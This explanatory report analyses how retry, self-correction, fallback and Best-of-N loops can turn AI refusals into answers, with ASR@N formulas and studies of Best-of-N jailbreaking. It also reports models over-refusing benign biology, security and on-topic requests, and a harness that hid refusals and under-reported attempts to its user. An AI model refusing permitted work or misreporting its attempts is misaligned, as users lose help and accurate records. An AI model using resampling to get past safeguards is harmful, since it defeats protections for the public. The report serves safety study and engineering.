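# Retry and Self-Correction Loops and Their Effect on AI Refusals

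## Refusals, retries and the software around a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A refusal is any outcome in which the model, or a safety system attached to it, declines a request. Often no person reads the refusal, because another program sent the request and has to decide what to do next.

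The software around a model is called a scaffold, or harness. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and decides what happens after each answer. Many scaffolds contain a retry loop, which tries again after a failure. Retrying is a long-standing and sensible practice, because connections drop and models occasionally leave out a bracket. But if a loop counts refusals as failures, it repeats the request until the model returns something other than a refusal, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. This sometimes helps, because models mistakenly refuse some requests that the developer's own policy would allow, but it can also produce an answer that the policy exists to prevent.

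### Why one request can get two different answers

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A guide from the University of New Mexico explains that, at each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then samples from that distribution. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so a response that starts with "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Here is" will probably continue as an answer. When both openings have some probability, the same model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on another.

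Temperature is a setting that reshapes the odds before the draw. Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, a short reference entry for programmers, gives the mechanism: the software divides the model's raw scores (logits) by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. For a token *i* with score *z* and a temperature *T*,

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a response can open in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 a refusal has a probability of 95% and an answer 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of an answer drops to about 0.3%. At 2, it rises to about 19%. Because a higher temperature evens out the probabilities, it also leads to more refusals of requests that the model nearly always answers.

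Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often models' refusals change when the same request is repeated. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of these requests only varied between refusals and partial answers. If partial answers count as refusals, the average over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so about one request in nine sometimes got full compliance and sometimes did not.

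The responses varied much more on some topics than on others. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. These results all come from small models, and Larsen leaves open whether responses from large ones vary as much.

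In these tests, the models were less consistent at higher temperatures. The share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses became less coherent and so gave less usable help.

Responses can still vary at a temperature of 0, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses for only 17.6% of Larsen's requests, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.4%, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. Some models no longer let developers change the temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a program sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and Pozo Ramos reports the same for every Claude model released after Opus 4.6. Developers therefore can't make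 refusals on those models more consistent by lowering the temperature.

### Five outcomes that look like one failure

A program that files a company's incoming reports might send each document to a model and ask for a summary in JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. In this example, the fields are a title, a date and a list of main points. The program then parses the answer, which means reading the text into those fields. If parsing fails, it tries again, up to five attempts in total. A single attempt might fail to produce a summary for at least five reasons.

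The first is a network error, where the connection drops or the server has too many requests to handle. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes these failures from completed responses. A failed request returns an error code, such as 429 for a rate limit, while a completed response includes a "stop reason" that records why the model stopped writing. When a server is busy, the usual remedy is to send the same request again a little later, which has no bearing on safety.

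A malformed answer differs from a refusal because the model tried to do the job. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the usual defects, including invalid syntax, missing fields and wrong data types. An answer can also break off because it reached its length limit, and raising the limit fixes this.

The model can also write the refusal itself. The program then receives a sentence or two of prose explaining that the model cannot help, instead of the expected JSON.

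A classifier decline may look to a user like a refusal from the model writing the answers, but it comes from a separate safety classifier. Several current Claude models come with such classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a decline arrives as a normal, successful response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". It can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through an answer, in which case the developer should discard the partial text. Because the response counts as a success, monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it. Some declines are mistaken, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work can trigger the "cyber" category.

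The last outcome, a blocked tool action, arises only when the model can act as well as write. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model in a decision-making loop that uses external tools to carry out tasks of many steps. Suppose the summary program lets the model open files, and the model asks for one in a folder that the company's rules put off limits. The scaffold blocks the action. The model itself has not refused, and it may well look for another way to the same file. An agent can also start a task and refuse partway through. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of the refusals in their tests came this late, when the agent might already have gathered information or called outside services. A retry after a late refusal may therefore start with some of that work already done.

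A program that checks only whether it received a summary can't tell these cases apart. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* distinguishes them by checking for a truncated answer, a refusal and an interruption by the content filter before it parses anything, and it catches network errors separately.

### The parts of a retry loop

The hurried version of the summary program needs only a few lines:

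```
repeat up to 5 times:
    answer = ask the model to summarize the document as JSON
    if the answer parses: return it and stop
report a failure
```

Four features describe any loop of this kind: what produces the attempts, the accept test that decides whether an answer is good enough to stop, what changes between attempts, and the attempt budget, which is the maximum number of attempts per request. Here, one model with fixed settings produces the attempts, the parser is the accept test, only the random draw changes between attempts, and the budget is five.

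Suppose one of the documents is a public safety bulletin about a chemical spill. The model misreads the request as harmful and replies that it cannot help with hazardous chemicals. The parser looks for an opening brace, finds the letter "I" and reports an error. The loop then tries again, as it would after a missing comma. The model refuses a second time, but on the third attempt it writes a good summary. The summary parses and the program files it, without anyone at the company learning about the two refusals.

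This did no harm here because the refusals were mistaken. But the code has no line about refusals and would have treated a well-founded one the same way, because the accept test checks the form of an answer, and a refusal in prose has the wrong form whatever its reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer a feature that makes a model follow a schema, a formal description of the fields, as it writes, but refusals are an exception. Anthropic lets the refusal message take precedence over the schema, so the output may not match it, and OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field because they need not follow the schema either. Once the feature has removed most formatting errors, the remaining failures are largely truncated answers and refusals. A retry loop that a developer wrote for bad formatting and left in place will then use many of its retries on refusals.

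The accept test can also mistake a refusal for a valid summary. A model might return valid JSON whose only main point is that it cannot summarize the document. Because the JSON parses, the loop stops and the refusal is saved as a summary.

A small change to the program, checking the stop reason, avoids the search. The sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons* also requests a summary of an article. If the stop reason is "refusal", the code tells the user to revise the prompt and returns nothing.

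Retry budgets also need care because one retry loop can run inside another. If the summary program makes five attempts and a software library it uses makes three for each one, the model may receive the same document 15 times. Anthropic advises developers to set the budget for each request rather than for a whole turn or session, since a single turn can produce several refusals when an agent delegates work to subagents.

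### Four kinds of loop

Retry loops differ most in what they change between attempts.

The summary program as written above is a resampling loop, which sends the same words to the same model again and relies on chance to get a different response. This works well for an occasional formatting error, but it gets past a refusal only if the model sometimes complies with that request. Most of the harmful requests in Larsen's tests got the same label in all 20 runs.

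Rewording changes the request after a failure. The summary program might add "return only JSON", or explain that the document is a public bulletin and that the company needs the facts for its records. A person can write these variants in advance, or a second model can generate them as needed. A sample-code comment in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons suggests that developers consider rephrasing or modifying a refused request. For the spill bulletin, the added context may be what the model lacked, but the same technique lets a loop try one framing after another until the model complies.

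In self-correction, the model receives its last attempt and feedback on it. The summary program would send back the failed answer with the parser's message that it expected a brace at the first character, and request a corrected version. For a missing comma, this is more efficient than resending the same request without feedback. After a refusal, the feedback is misleading because it treats a decision not to help as a formatting mistake.

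Each round of self-correction also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can change how often a model refuses. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded agents' prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's started near 80% and fell by at least half. A few failed summaries add far less text than that, but an agent that carries a long log of its own errors might add as much.

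Fallback sends a failed or refused request, such as one to summarize the bulletin, to a different model. Some providers now build this into their products for requests that a classifier declines. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse a refused request again, but says another Claude model can usually answer it. The outcome then depends on the policy and training of the next model in the list, and the most permissive model may determine what the whole system answers.

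Real scaffolds mix the four. A program might resample twice, then report the error back, then switch models, all within one budget of five.

### Best-of-N, ASR@N and the judge

Best-of-N is closely related to the retry loop. It draws N answers and keeps the one that scores highest on some measure, whereas a retry loop stops at the first answer that passes. If the summary program drew five answers for the bulletin and kept the most complete summary, it would discard any refusals because they would score lowest, provided that at least one answer was a real summary.

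Researchers can measure how repeated attempts affect safety with the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer in N attempts. In a test with five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, 20 harmful answers out of 500 would give a per-answer rate of 4%. ASR@5 would be 11% if those 20 answers were spread over 11 requests, but 4% if they all came from the same four. How quickly ASR@N rises with N therefore depends on how the harmful answers are distributed across requests.

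In a test, the judge is the person, rule or model that decides which answers are harmful. It is separate from the accept test, which runs inside the working program and, in the summary example, does not consider harm. Most large tests use a model as the judge to save money, but such judges are far from exact. When Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses, they agreed on 89.1%. Claude labeled 940 responses as full compliance that Llama labeled as refusals, and the reverse happened six times.

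A judge can even label identical responses differently. For 154 of the requests, Qwen 2.5 7B produced five responses that matched character for character, and for nine of those requests Claude gave the five copies mixed labels. Such errors affect ASR@N more than a rate per answer, because one harmful label in N attempts is enough to count a request as a success for the attacker, and every further attempt adds another chance of a mistaken harmful label.

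## Does a retry loop optimize against refusals?

The summary program got past two refusals without containing a single line about them. The argument that this can happen to any refusal, including one that was right, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's refusals are partly random, so a request that gets a refusal on one attempt can get an answer on the next.
2. The loop counts a refusal as a failure and tries again.
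3. The accept test carries no information about whether the refusal was warranted.
4. The loop therefore returns answers to requests that the model usually declines.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true only of some models and some programs.

### How random refusals are

Larsen ran each of 876 harmful requests 20 times on each of four small models. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once, and the other 87% never did. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts to get full compliance was two, and five attempts were enough for 69%.

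A model that declines a request 20 times may still comply on a later attempt. If it has a 10% chance of complying on each attempt, it will decline 20 times in a row about one time in eight. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, with the wording unchanged, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. None of their three judging methods found a success with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted half of the requests as successes.

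Larger and newer models seem more consistent when a refused prompt is repeated. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, then sent each refused prompt outside the harmful set to the same model four more times. The share of these prompts that received both a refusal and an answer was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol, 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 9% and 11% for the other four models. These figures count a response only when two judge models agreed on its label. Under the loosest rule for disputed responses, every model's share rises to between 21.8% and 34.5%, so Jordan treats the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

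Most refusals by current models would therefore probably recur if the same prompt were repeated, at least for benign or merely controversial prompts. Jordan did not repeat the harmful prompts. The argument requires only that a minority of requests are sometimes refused and sometimes answered, but the size of that minority limits how much a loop can do by resampling.

### Whether the loop treats a refusal as a failure

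Whether a retry loop optimizes against refusals depends on its code, and a developer can check by reading the code or running a test. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of Crewroom, a desktop agent program that Joshi built. The test replaced the model with a scripted provider that sends prepared replies. When a reply carried a refusal in the separate field for refusals, Crewroom announced an empty reply and asked again. Its rule for retrying after empty replies had covered the refusal by accident.

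The argument does not apply to programs that stop at a refusal, such as Anthropic's sample code for summarizing an article. It also does not apply when a refusal passes the accept test, because the loop then stops.

### What the accept test can and cannot tell

A parser checks only form, so it accepts a well-formed answer whether the request is harmful or harmless. A developer can add a safety filter to the accept test, but this changes the argument, which then has to account for the filter's errors.

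An answer that passes the loop's test need not be harmful. In the 100-response experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, every one of the 50 requests got at least one response without a standard refusal phrase, but the judge model counted only half of the requests as successes, and an informal reading by one author put the figure at about 42%. Some of the remaining responses were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. A loop that accepts anything other than a refusal would have stopped at such text and done no harm. A stricter test that requires complete fields and sensible values would reject more of this text and keep retrying, which could make the loop more likely to end with a usable harmful answer.

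### What repetition does to the odds

Suppose that the model refuses a given request with probability r on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that every response other than a refusal passes the accept test. The chance that all N attempts end in a refusal is

r^N,

and the chance that the loop returns an answer is 1 − r^N. For a request that the model refuses 99% of the time, five attempts raise the chance of an answer from 1% to 4.9%. It passes 50% at 69 attempts.

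With no limit on attempts, the loop always ends in an answer as long as r is below 1. A particular answer y, which has probability p(y) on a single attempt, can arrive on the first attempt, or on the second after one refusal, or on the third after two, and so on. The total is

p(y) × (1 + r + r² + …) = p(y) / (1 − r).

Retrying until the model answers removes the refusals and makes every answer more probable by the same factor. The result is the model's own distribution conditioned on not refusing, so the loop doesn't favor harmful answers over harmless ones. If one in ten of the model's answers to a request would be dangerous, one in ten of the loop's answers will be too.

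KL divergence measures how far a new probability distribution has moved from an old one, by averaging, over draws from the new one, the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome has become. Here that factor is 1/(1 − r) for every answer, so the divergence is simply

log(1 / (1 − r)).

At a refusal rate of r = 99%, the KL divergence from the original distribution is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At r = 50% it is 0.7, and at r = 5% it is only 0.05. The more often the model refuses, the further an unlimited loop moves the output distribution. This is still the smallest change that removes refusals completely.

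A loop with a budget of N moves the distribution less than an unlimited one. It returns the same distribution as Best-of-N with a score of 1 for any answer and 0 for any refusal, so results about Best-of-N apply. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between Best-of-N and the original model, though many papers have used it as the exact value. In their counterexample, two outcomes are equally likely and one scores higher, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the bound grows without limit as N increases.

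A retry loop also has two outcomes that matter, although they are rarely equally likely. Its exact divergence is

r^N × log(r^(N−1)) + (1 − r^N) × log((1 − r^N) / (1 − r)).

For a request with r = 99%, the figures are:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of an answer | Exact KL (nats) | log N − (N − 1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.27 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4.60 | 5.91 |
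| no limit | 100% | 4.61 | no limit |

At five attempts, the bound on KL divergence is about 20 times the true value, because the loop still returns a refusal 95% of the time. KL divergence also measures only how much the outputs change, not whether the change is harmful. The numbers are the same for a harmless request that the model refuses 99% of the time, even though fewer refusals would be an improvement in that case.

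### Optimization without training or attack

In this limited sense the loop optimizes against refusals, because it selects outputs by a rule that refusals always fail. Training differs because it changes the model's weights, which affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a loop's effect ends when a developer deletes the loop. Training methods also often keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, as Beirami and colleagues describe. A retry loop has no such penalty, and only the number of attempts allowed limits how far it moves the output.

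Published safety scores and incomplete logs can both hide this effect. The scores don't change because the model's weights don't, so a developer who looks them up may find a refusal rate for single attempts that doesn't apply to the finished product. If the summary program logs only its last attempt, the spill bulletin looks like an ordinary success. In the test where Crewroom treated a refusal as an empty reply, Joshi notes, the user never learned that the model had refused. In a test where the provider was always overloaded, Crewroom sent 18 requests but showed the user a count that never went above "2 of 10" and wrote "after 3 attempts" in its log. Anthropic's servers provide a better record. When they pass a declined request to another model, the response lists every attempt, including the ones that ended in a refusal.

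Unlike a deliberate attacker, an ordinary retry loop doesn't choose harmful requests, reword them or search the results for a useful one, and most of the requests it handles are harmless. But an attacker who submits requests through somebody else's loop gets several attempts at each, and the model's provider may find it hard to tell an attacker's repeated requests from an ordinary loop's. Anthropic charges for some classifier declines to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When a decline arrives before any output, it charges only in three categories where it has measured few mistaken declines. A well-meaning developer whose loop keeps triggering declines in those categories also pays.

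### Four hard cases

Some loops retry only after a format error or similar failure. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, reruns a task if the output does not parse, the answer is empty, a tool fails or time runs out, but it keeps wrong answers as they are. The rule doesn't mention refusals, so a refusal in prose may or may not count as output that does not parse. Suppose a harmful request gets a refusal 98% of the time, a malformed answer 1% and a valid answer 1%. Unlimited retries raise the chance of a valid answer to 1.01% if the loop stops at refusals and retries only malformed answers, but to 100% if refusals also count as malformed.

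A user who presses "regenerate" after a refusal faces the same r^N chance that all N attempts will be refused. This user has read the refusal and decided to ask again, and may know that it was a mistake. The provider's single-attempt refusal rate still overstates how often a persistent user ends up with a refusal.

If a refusal is fully deterministic, r is 1 and r^N is 1 for any N. Resampling then wastes money, and the loop can succeed only by changing the wording or the model. Responses at temperature 0 are nearly, but not fully, deterministic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

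The model may also give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part. If the accept test passes that answer, the loop stops at a safe and possibly useful result. In the same Llama tests, 10.9% of responses were partial answers and 5.9% were full compliance, so a loop that accepts any non-refusal might often stop at a partial answer. If the test requires every field to be filled in, the loop would reject the partial answer and continue toward full compliance. The company wants full compliance for the chemical spill bulletin, but not for a request about making the chemical.

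### How often refusals are mistaken

The case for retrying rests on mistaken refusals. Strong evidence shows that models make them, but the rate varies widely with the kind of request. Models now rarely refuse prompts from older test sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. On one such set, XSTest, Jordan measured refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8%. On FalseReject, which is newer and harder, the six models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts. These rates count only refusals written by the model itself. Classifiers stopped a further 13% of the FalseReject prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and they accounted for about half of that model's refusals across the whole collection.

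Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 benign biology research prompts, which each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Twelve prompts are too few to establish a general rate, but Opus 4.7 would be almost useless for research that resembled them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from an authorized cyber defense competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse prompts with security-sensitive terms, and they refused the most critical defensive tasks most often.

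Companies that restrict a model to one job face the same problem with their own rules. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) set up open models as 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for booking medical appointments, and asked each assistant 50 questions that its instructions allowed. Three annotators had agreed that every question was allowed. In English, Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.4% of the questions, and Phi-4-mini refused about a third.

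Repeating a request is not always a good way to get past a mistaken refusal. Mistaken refusals can be stable too, like warranted ones, and most of the refused prompts in Jordan's retests did not produce a mixture of refusals and answers. Adding an explanation can backfire. In the cyber defense data, requests stating that the user had authorization were refused more often. Changing what the request asks for worked far better. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that had drawn mixed responses. The new versions asked for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on every attempt. An explanation may or may not be enough for a user who wanted instructions or code.

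### The trade in 10,000 requests

To see what a loop gains and loses, suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,900 are benign and 100 are harmful. On each attempt, it has a 5% chance of mistakenly refusing a benign request and a 98% chance of refusing a harmful one. This model is strict, since the refusal rates Jordan measured on the harmful benchmarks ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%, without classifier declines. Suppose also that attempts are independent and that every answer to a harmful request is harmful.

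With one attempt, there are 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 mistaken refusals and 100 × 0.02 = 2 harmful answers. With five attempts, mistaken refusals fall to 9,900 × 0.05^5 = 0.003, effectively none, and harmful answers rise to 100 × (1 − 0.98^5) = 9.6.

| Attempts allowed | Mistaken refusals left | Harmful answers | Harmful share of requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 2 | 25 | 4.0 | 80% |
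| 3 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 7.8 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 9.6 | over 99% |

Overall, the loop turns about 65 refusals of benign requests into answers for each additional harmful answer it produces. Most people would accept that tradeoff if the harmful answers were insults, but not if they were instructions for a weapon.

However, almost all of the benefit comes from the first retry, while the harm grows by a similar amount with each attempt. The second attempt answers 470 benign requests that had been refused and adds about two harmful answers. The fourth answers about one more benign request and adds nearly two harmful answers. Even a developer who cares mostly about mistaken refusals therefore has little reason to allow five attempts.

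The last column of the table shows that the program does have some information about whether a refusal was warranted, despite the premise that it has none. Only 1% of the original requests are harmful, compared with 17% of those refused once and 80% of those refused twice. In this example, repeated refusal is good evidence that the model is right, and a loop that discards refusals and tries again ignores that evidence.

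All of this assumes independent attempts, but real attempts are correlated because the same words go to the same model. In the extreme case, every request has a fixed outcome, so the model refuses the same 495 benign requests and answers the same two harmful ones on every attempt. For a case in between, suppose that 85% of the requests in each group have a fixed outcome and the other 15% get a fresh draw on every attempt. Five attempts then have 15% of the effect they would have if all attempts were independent. They eliminate about 74 mistaken refusals instead of 495, leaving about 421, and add 1.1 harmful answers instead of 7.6, for a total of 3.1.

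Correlation between attempts also weakens the evidence from repeated refusals. In the 85% case, the share of refused requests that are harmful rises only from 17% after one refusal to 19% after two, because a second refusal mostly repeats the first. Anthropic expects its classifier declines to be strongly correlated. After another model takes over a conversation, Anthropic's servers skip the original model for about an hour to avoid paying for an attempt that would predictably fail.

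Outcomes of repeated attempts may be more correlated in one group than in the other. If the model mostly repeats its mistaken refusals of benign requests but varies more in its responses to harmful ones, a retry loop adds harmful answers and few benign ones. If the pattern were reversed, retrying would look better than it does here. Requests within each group also differ in difficulty, which changes how quickly harmful answers accumulate.

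## How the chance of a harmful answer grows with repeated attempts

In the example with 10,000 requests, every harmful request had the same 2% chance of getting a harmful answer. In real tests, the chance varies between requests, and the attack success rate at N (ASR@N) depends on that variation as well as on the average chance.

### From one request to a whole test

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a particular request produces a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, all N of them avoid harm with probability (1 − p)^N, just as all N end in refusals with probability r^N. ASR@N is one minus the average of this probability over the requests in the test:

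ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N],

where E means the average over requests.

If p is 1% for every request, ASR@1 is 1% and ASR@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If p is instead 0 for half of the requests and 2% for the other half, ASR@1 is still 1%, but ASR@100 is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or 43%, and no number of attempts can raise the rate above 50%. If 1% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts are made.

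| How p varies between requests | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% for half, 0 for half | 1% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 50% for one in 50, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 100% for one in 100, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these four cases. For a given average p, ASR@N is highest when p is the same for every request. When p varies, more of the harmful answers fall on the same few requests, and only the first harmful answer to a request adds to ASR@N. ASR@N therefore can't exceed 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N.

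The effect of the spread of p also depends on the number of attempts. The first two rows of the table are almost equal at ten attempts but 20 points apart at 100, because it takes many attempts to see that half of the requests never produce a harmful answer. The third row levels off within five attempts because its few weak requests produce harmful answers almost immediately.

### Ten thousand attempts per request

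Attackers can retry many more times than any ordinary loop does. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to give an answer that its safety training would normally prevent. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak that automatically altered a harmful request and resent it until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its attempt limit. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper first appeared in 2024, and developers have since replaced both models several times, so these rates describe older models.

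The shape of the curve has held up better than the rates. Hughes and colleagues found that for text, images and audio, success kept rising with the number of attempts in a way that resembled a power law, in which a quantity changes in proportion to some fixed power of N. That was odd, because under the formula for a single request, the chance of still having no harmful answer falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If p is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 0.004% after 1,000.

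### Where the power law comes from

The same puzzle had turned up in mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) had small models attempt each problem thousands of times, and the average success rate again followed a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reanalyzed both sets of data: 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. They found that the failure rate on each problem or request did fall exponentially with repeated attempts, and that the power law appeared only in the average.

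This happens because the requests that have not produced a harmful answer after N attempts are mostly those with a p below about 1/N. After 100 attempts, a request with a p of 10% has about a 0.003% chance of having produced no harmful answer, while one with a p of 0.1% has a 90% chance. The curve at large N therefore depends on how many requests have a p close to zero.

Suppose that, near zero, the density of requests with a given p is C × p^(b−1) for some constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the share of requests that have produced no harmful answer is approximately

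1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C Γ(b) N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number for a fixed b. This is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the result for the negative logarithm of ASR@N, which is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N once ASR@N is high. They also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero.

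In the simplest example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then b is 1, and the share of requests left is exactly 1/(N + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many requests. When b is below 1, more requests have a p near zero, and the remaining share falls more slowly. At b = 0.4, cutting that share to a tenth takes about 316 times as many attempts.

Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the jailbreaking data, with an attack success rate that rose faster than a power law. Every request to it produced a harmful answer within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise.

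Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a formula that covers both patterns. Let m be the lowest value that p approaches for any request. For large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) N^(−ν) (1 − m)^N,

where c and ν describe how many requests lie close to that minimum. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, m is 0, the last factor is 1 and the power law returns. If even the safest request has, say, a 2% chance of a harmful answer, the last factor takes over, and after 200 attempts fewer than 2% of requests can remain.

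In experiments on open Llama and OLMo models, Halder and colleagues found that the chance of a harmful answer grew slowly, following a power law, when they sent harmful requests without an attack. Adding a strong attack could produce the faster growth, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law even under attack. An ordinary retry loop adds no attack, so the slow growth is the better estimate for it, at least for the models in these experiments.

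Some requests may have a p of exactly 0, in which case ASR@N levels off below 100%. Testing cannot prove that p is 0, since even 100 attempts without a harmful answer are compatible with a p of up to about 3%. The difference between a p of 0 and a very small p matters little over five attempts, but it can greatly change ASR@N after 10,000.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts at every request is expensive, so testers want to predict the curve from a smaller sample. A naive method estimates p for each request as its observed share of harmful answers and puts those estimates into the formula. The predicted curve is too low, because a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts gets a p of 0, which implies that it will never produce one.

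Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a method called SABER that avoids this error. It assumes that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The method finds the values of α and β that best explain the number of harmful answers to each request. A request with none in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is low, not that it is zero. For large N, the model gives

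1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

so α plays the part of the exponent b. The version that worked best in most tests starts from the success rate that the testers actually measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 74% of requests have produced a harmful answer after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.26 × 0.1^0.4, or about 90%.

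Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using 100 attempts at each to predict ASR@1000. They covered 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. SABER's predictions differed from the measured value by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. Its largest error was predicting 82.5% when the measured value was 88.6%. In nine of the 12 combinations, the prediction was too low and so understated the risk.

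The method also did well with much smaller samples. In one combination, it used ten attempts per request to predict 93.1% for 50 attempts. The measured figure was 93.3%, and the naive prediction was 70.6%. With 100 attempts per request, the average error rose from 1.7 points for the full set of requests to 2.1 for 80 requests and 2.9 for 40.

The fitted values of α and β apply to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and can be very different for another. On GPT-4.1-mini, the attack method of Hughes and colleagues left 16.7% of requests without a harmful answer after 200 attempts and 7.4% after 1,000. For a second method, a model trained to write attack text, the same increase in attempts reduced that share only from 33.1% to 24.8%. The second method was more successful on a single attempt, but the first had overtaken it by the 15th. A ranking of attacks or defenses based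 on one attempt can therefore be wrong for a loop that makes a dozen or so.

### The same request, 100 times

In all of these attacks the program altered the request, which an innocent resampling loop doesn't do. The closest analogue to such a loop is the October 2026 experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B. They got four different values for ASR@100, depending on who judged the answers:

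| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Search for standard refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Judge model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

The phrase search counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so its 100% includes incoherent text. The classifier gives each response a risk score and was trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In this test it was applied to only one response per request, which a separate scoring model had picked from the 100. Its 80% is hard to interpret because the classifier gave one attack a 0% success rate, while the judge model gave the same attack 37%.

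The judge model's verdicts on which requests had succeeded largely matched the human reader's, which makes a figure of 40% to 50% more believable than 80% or 100%. The figure is still rough because the experiment ran once on one small model from 2023, nobody had validated the judge model for this purpose, and the human reader applied no fixed criteria. Nguyen and colleagues also don't establish how much of the increase comes from harmful behavior that training had suppressed but not removed, and how much from incoherent text that the judge model wrongly counted as successes.

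### Developers' figures for repeated attempts

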